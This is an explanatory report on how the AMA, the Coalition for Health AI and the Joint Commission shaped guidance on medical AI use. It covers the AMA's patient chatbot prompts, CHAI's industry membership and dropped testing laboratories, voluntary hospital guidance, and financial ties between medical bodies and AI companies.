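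Doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. The most common use in the survey was summarising research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to help with a diagnosis. The survey doesn't show how much of this work relies on the labs' models.

The AMA also asked doctors what they wanted patients to use AI for. Most were comfortable with patients asking it about medicines (68%) and general health (64%), but nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret pathology or radiology results. They were divided on whether patients should use it for new symptoms before a visit, which 40% sometimes or definitely wanted and 35% rarely or never did.

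### The AMA's prompts for patients

Older advice on searching for symptoms focused on judging websites. The US National Library of Medicine, for example, taught people to check who ran a health site and who paid for it. Chatbots make these checks harder because they blend many sources into one reply. In the AMA article *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor's appointment*, Henry calls Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT "a Dr. Google on steroids" because their summaries can sound like a medical professional.

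The American Medical Association's advice to patients was still fairly strict in March 2026. *What to know about AI in health* (2026), its one-page handout, said AI could help people learn about symptoms and prepare for an appointment. But it told anyone who was sick or hurt not to rely on AI, and everyone never to enter "personal, private information".

Two months later the association published an infographic, the American Medical Association's *AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), with five prompts that patients could copy. They can use these to:

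- describe their symptoms and ask for common causes, how the causes differ, and which details would narrow them down
- give their age, gender, lifestyle and goals, and ask what they need to know
- ask for a simple explanation of a medical term, a diagnosis or a doctor's instructions
- compare the benefits, risks and side effects of the treatments for a named condition
- ask which questions to put to their doctor.

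The AMA conceded that patients could discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot and get an answer fitted to their circumstances, and it supplied prompts for doing so. It also softened its privacy rule, now telling patients to "avoid" sharing personal or identifying details, though one of the prompts calls for several personal ones. Age and lifestyle rarely identify anyone by themselves, so the two instructions are compatible, but a patient could easily be unsure how much to share.

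The AMA left diagnosis and treatment decisions to doctors. The infographic says that AI can't diagnose, can sound confident when it is wrong, and may rely on outdated information. It advises patients not to rely on AI in an emergency, and to seek immediate care or call 911 for serious or sudden symptoms.

That caution helps only people who recognise an emergency. The woman with a swollen calf and some breathlessness might not, and could reasonably start with the prompt about symptoms. The prompts don't include questions about whether any of the possible causes is dangerous or which signs mean she should get help now. This is a serious omission because ChatGPT Health often underrated emergencies in the Mount Sinai test.

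The infographic also leaves out a useful part of the March advice, which was to check where AI information comes from. None of its five prompts includes a request for sources. A month later, AMA delegates demanded that doctors be able to see the evidence behind an AI recommendation, and patients need that at least as much.

The AMA's symptom prompt asks for several possible causes and no single diagnosis, much like the answer OpenAI approved for a dizzy user in its 2025 Model Spec. The similarity is only weak evidence that the AMA borrowed from OpenAI, because the AMA doesn't credit OpenAI and the distinction between information and diagnosis is much older than either document.

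The popularity of chatbots better explains the new advice. *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (Physicians Practice, 2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health-policy research group, in which a third of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% had uploaded test results or clinical notes. The American Medical Association (AMA) says in its announcement, *New AMA infographic helps patients safely navigate AI in healthcare*, that best practices and "recent advances in AI-powered health tools" inspired its advice. The AI labs therefore influenced the AMA by releasing products that patients liked, but no one has shown that they asked it for anything.

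The American Medical Association's support is still qualified. Its *AI chatbots for health* presents the same prompts alongside its call for stronger federal safeguards. Other organizations faced the same difficulty over privacy. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), which Congress created to support the FDA, quotes advice to tell a chatbot about any existing health condition but also warns people not to share sensitive information, which for most patients includes their health conditions.

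### Who belongs to the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings medical organisations and technology companies together to write standards. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found it in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. CHAI's early members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) became a nonprofit company with its own board in March 2024. CHAI (2024) named 20 nonprofit founding partners, mostly hospital systems, and four from industry: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health. OpenAI joined later, according to *Breaking News* (2025), a republished newsletter. Orr-Ewing (2025), the coalition's director of strategy and policy, calls it "industry-led" in a set of slides and says that 75% of members define themselves as industry.

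CHAI's finances are modest and only partly public. The founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, and some start-ups share revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. It is unclear whether $1.25 million was the total or the amount from each system. Orr-Ewing also lists charitable foundations among CHAI's supporters. PlainCharity, which republishes tax data, puts CHAI's revenue at $2.6 million and classes it as a business league, the tax category for trade associations. None of these figures shows how much the large technology companies paid.

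CHAI's leaders first proposed a more demanding approach than guidance, calling in December 2023 for a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI products before hospitals bought them. Anderson later spoke of about 30 laboratories. When CHAI's members met in October 2024, they still hadn't settled who would pay for the laboratories or how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest.

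The coalition dropped the plan early the next year. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals were more interested in monitoring the tools they already had. One well-resourced hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Hospitals did need monitoring, but it is a poor substitute for outside testing before sale, which might have given buyers evidence independent of the seller.

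### What the joint guidance asks for

In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission published guidance for hospitals. The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations, according to CHAI (2025), so it can reach far more than a medical association can. Before publishing the guidance, it surveyed its accredited hospitals and reviewed several frameworks, including one from the federal standards agency NIST.

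*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, has seven elements. It is written for hospitals and states that it is "not intended to direct the development of AI tools". It affects developers only through the questions hospitals ask them and the contracts hospitals sign with them.

| Element | What hospitals should do | What reaches developers |
|---|---|---|
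| Policy and governance | Write AI policies, put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep the board informed | Nothing specific |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care, and get consent where relevant | Nothing specific |
| Data security | Encrypt patient data, restrict access and plan for breaches | Contract terms that limit their use of data, ban re-identifying patients and allow audits |
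| Quality monitoring | Check tools regularly, most often those closest to decisions about care | Questions about how they tested the tool and whether they will validate it on local data |
| Safety reporting | Report AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent organisation | Reports of local faults, as appropriate |
| Risk and bias | Check whether the tool works for the hospital's own patients | Questions about known risks, biases and limitations |
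| Training | Teach staff how to use each tool and where it fails | Nothing specific |

Suppose a hospital buys software from a start-up to write discharge summaries, and the start-up built it on an OpenAI model. The hospital can ask the start-up how it tested the summaries and whether they are less accurate for older patients. If OpenAI then updates the model and the summaries begin to omit medicines, regular checks should reveal the fault. The guidance also recommends that vendors have a channel for telling hospitals about updates, so that staff can test the software again. But the start-up can pass on only what OpenAI tells it, and OpenAI has no duty to the hospital under this guidance.

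Incident reporting is voluntary, and the reports conceal the hospital's identity. Hospitals may report more mistakes if they don't fear punishment. The two organisations also favour this approach because it avoids a "stifling regulatory burden". WHO, however, considers voluntary schemes insufficient. Patients choosing a hospital could not use these reports to learn about its AI errors.

CHAI followed with detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals the next week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* says the certification is voluntary and doesn't validate individual AI products. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that the New Jersey health system became the first to earn it in August.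 The Joint Commission could put much more pressure on hospitals by making these standards a condition of ordinary accreditation.

Doctors' adoption of AI clearly helped bring this about. Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's president, justified the certification by saying that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally. That figure presumably comes from the AMA and includes doctors who weren't sure.

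### The charge of industry self-regulation

Before CHAI published any guidance with the Joint Commission, critics had accused it of letting industry write its own rules. Reader (2024) quotes Julie Yoo of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, who objected that several of the proposed reviewers ran their own AI incubators. These reviewers might therefore have judged products that competed with their own. Yoo's firm also had an interest, because it invests in start-ups, but that doesn't answer her objection.

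Until July 2024, two federal officials sat on the coalition's board as non-voting members, which made the coalition look more official than it was. One of them, Troy Tazbaz, ran the FDA's digital health centre.

In October 2025, the Trump administration attacked a group backed by large technology companies. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing" to the group. They argued that those companies and big hospital systems might be using it to hold back smaller competitors.

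Anderson replied that CHAI "has nothing to do with government regulation". In Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, he said membership was voluntary, 700 of the 3,000 members were start-ups, and each company had only one seat in a working group. But Gizmodo reports that the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors.

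CHAI had no legal power and never built its national network of laboratories, so the charge that it regulated start-ups is weak. The concern about who writes the standards is more serious. The officials feared rules that would burden small developers, but the previous month's guidance had placed almost all the work on hospitals. If companies did influence that guidance, they more likely kept demands on developers light than made them heavy.

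Amazon and Microsoft later left the coalition. Amazon had already declined to renew its membership when *Breaking News* reported that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration's criticism. Anderson says no healthcare provider left.

### Money and working relationships

Medical bodies and technology companies are also connected through Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. He sat on CHAI's board and is on the National Academy of Medicine's *Committee Members* list for its AI code of conduct. The academy advises the country on health, and CHAI had agreed to let the code inform its working groups. Horvitz is also a doctor by training and an AI researcher, so his membership in both groups doesn't by itself show that he argued for Microsoft's interests.

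Publishers sell AI companies access to their articles. In May 2024 Informa, whose Taylor & Francis division publishes medical journals, announced an agreement with Microsoft that included an initial payment of more than $10 million. The publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA made content agreements in 2025 with OpenEvidence, the clinical search company in the NOHARM ranking. The AMA publishes JAMA, so it has a commercial relationship with a company that makes the kind of product it wants regulated.

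There is no sign that this relationship softened JAMA's rules. Its editors tightened their restrictions on authors' use of AI in August 2026, more than a year after the agreement. But these rules cover how people write papers, so a publisher could enforce them strictly and still sell its archive.

The FDA also uses AI. O'Neill and Makary wrote that the agency had introduced a tool for its staff by June 2025 and that thousands used it daily. Press reports that year said the tool, called Elsa, ran on Anthropic's Claude. A regulator that relies on a lab's model might hesitate to act against the lab, but it might also learn about the model's faults first-hand. The FDA's interest in monitoring general-purpose models doesn't look like favouritism.

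The AMA plans to work on standards with developers and others, guided by its Center for Digital Health and AI, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. Developers know how their products work, so excluding them would probably make the standards worse. The AMA could publish each draft with the companies' comments so that outsiders can judge the companies' influence.

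CHAI's model card is better evidence that industry affected the content of a standard. The card gives buyers a standard summary of an AI product's intended use, performance and risks. According to Orr-Ewing's slides, vendors share as much as they can "without compromising IP" (intellectual property). Anderson told Gizmodo that vendors and customers had agreed on the minimum disclosure together, and that a high-level description of the training data was enough. This limit protects companies' commercial secrets.

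Hospitals accepted that limit even though, as Anderson himself said, the party ultimately liable for a model's use is "not the vendor, it's the doctor, it's the health system". The AMA wants developers to disclose more and bear more of the liability. Doctors can't easily cite a vague card as a reason to refuse to sign off on a product's advice, but a court may still ask them why they trusted it.
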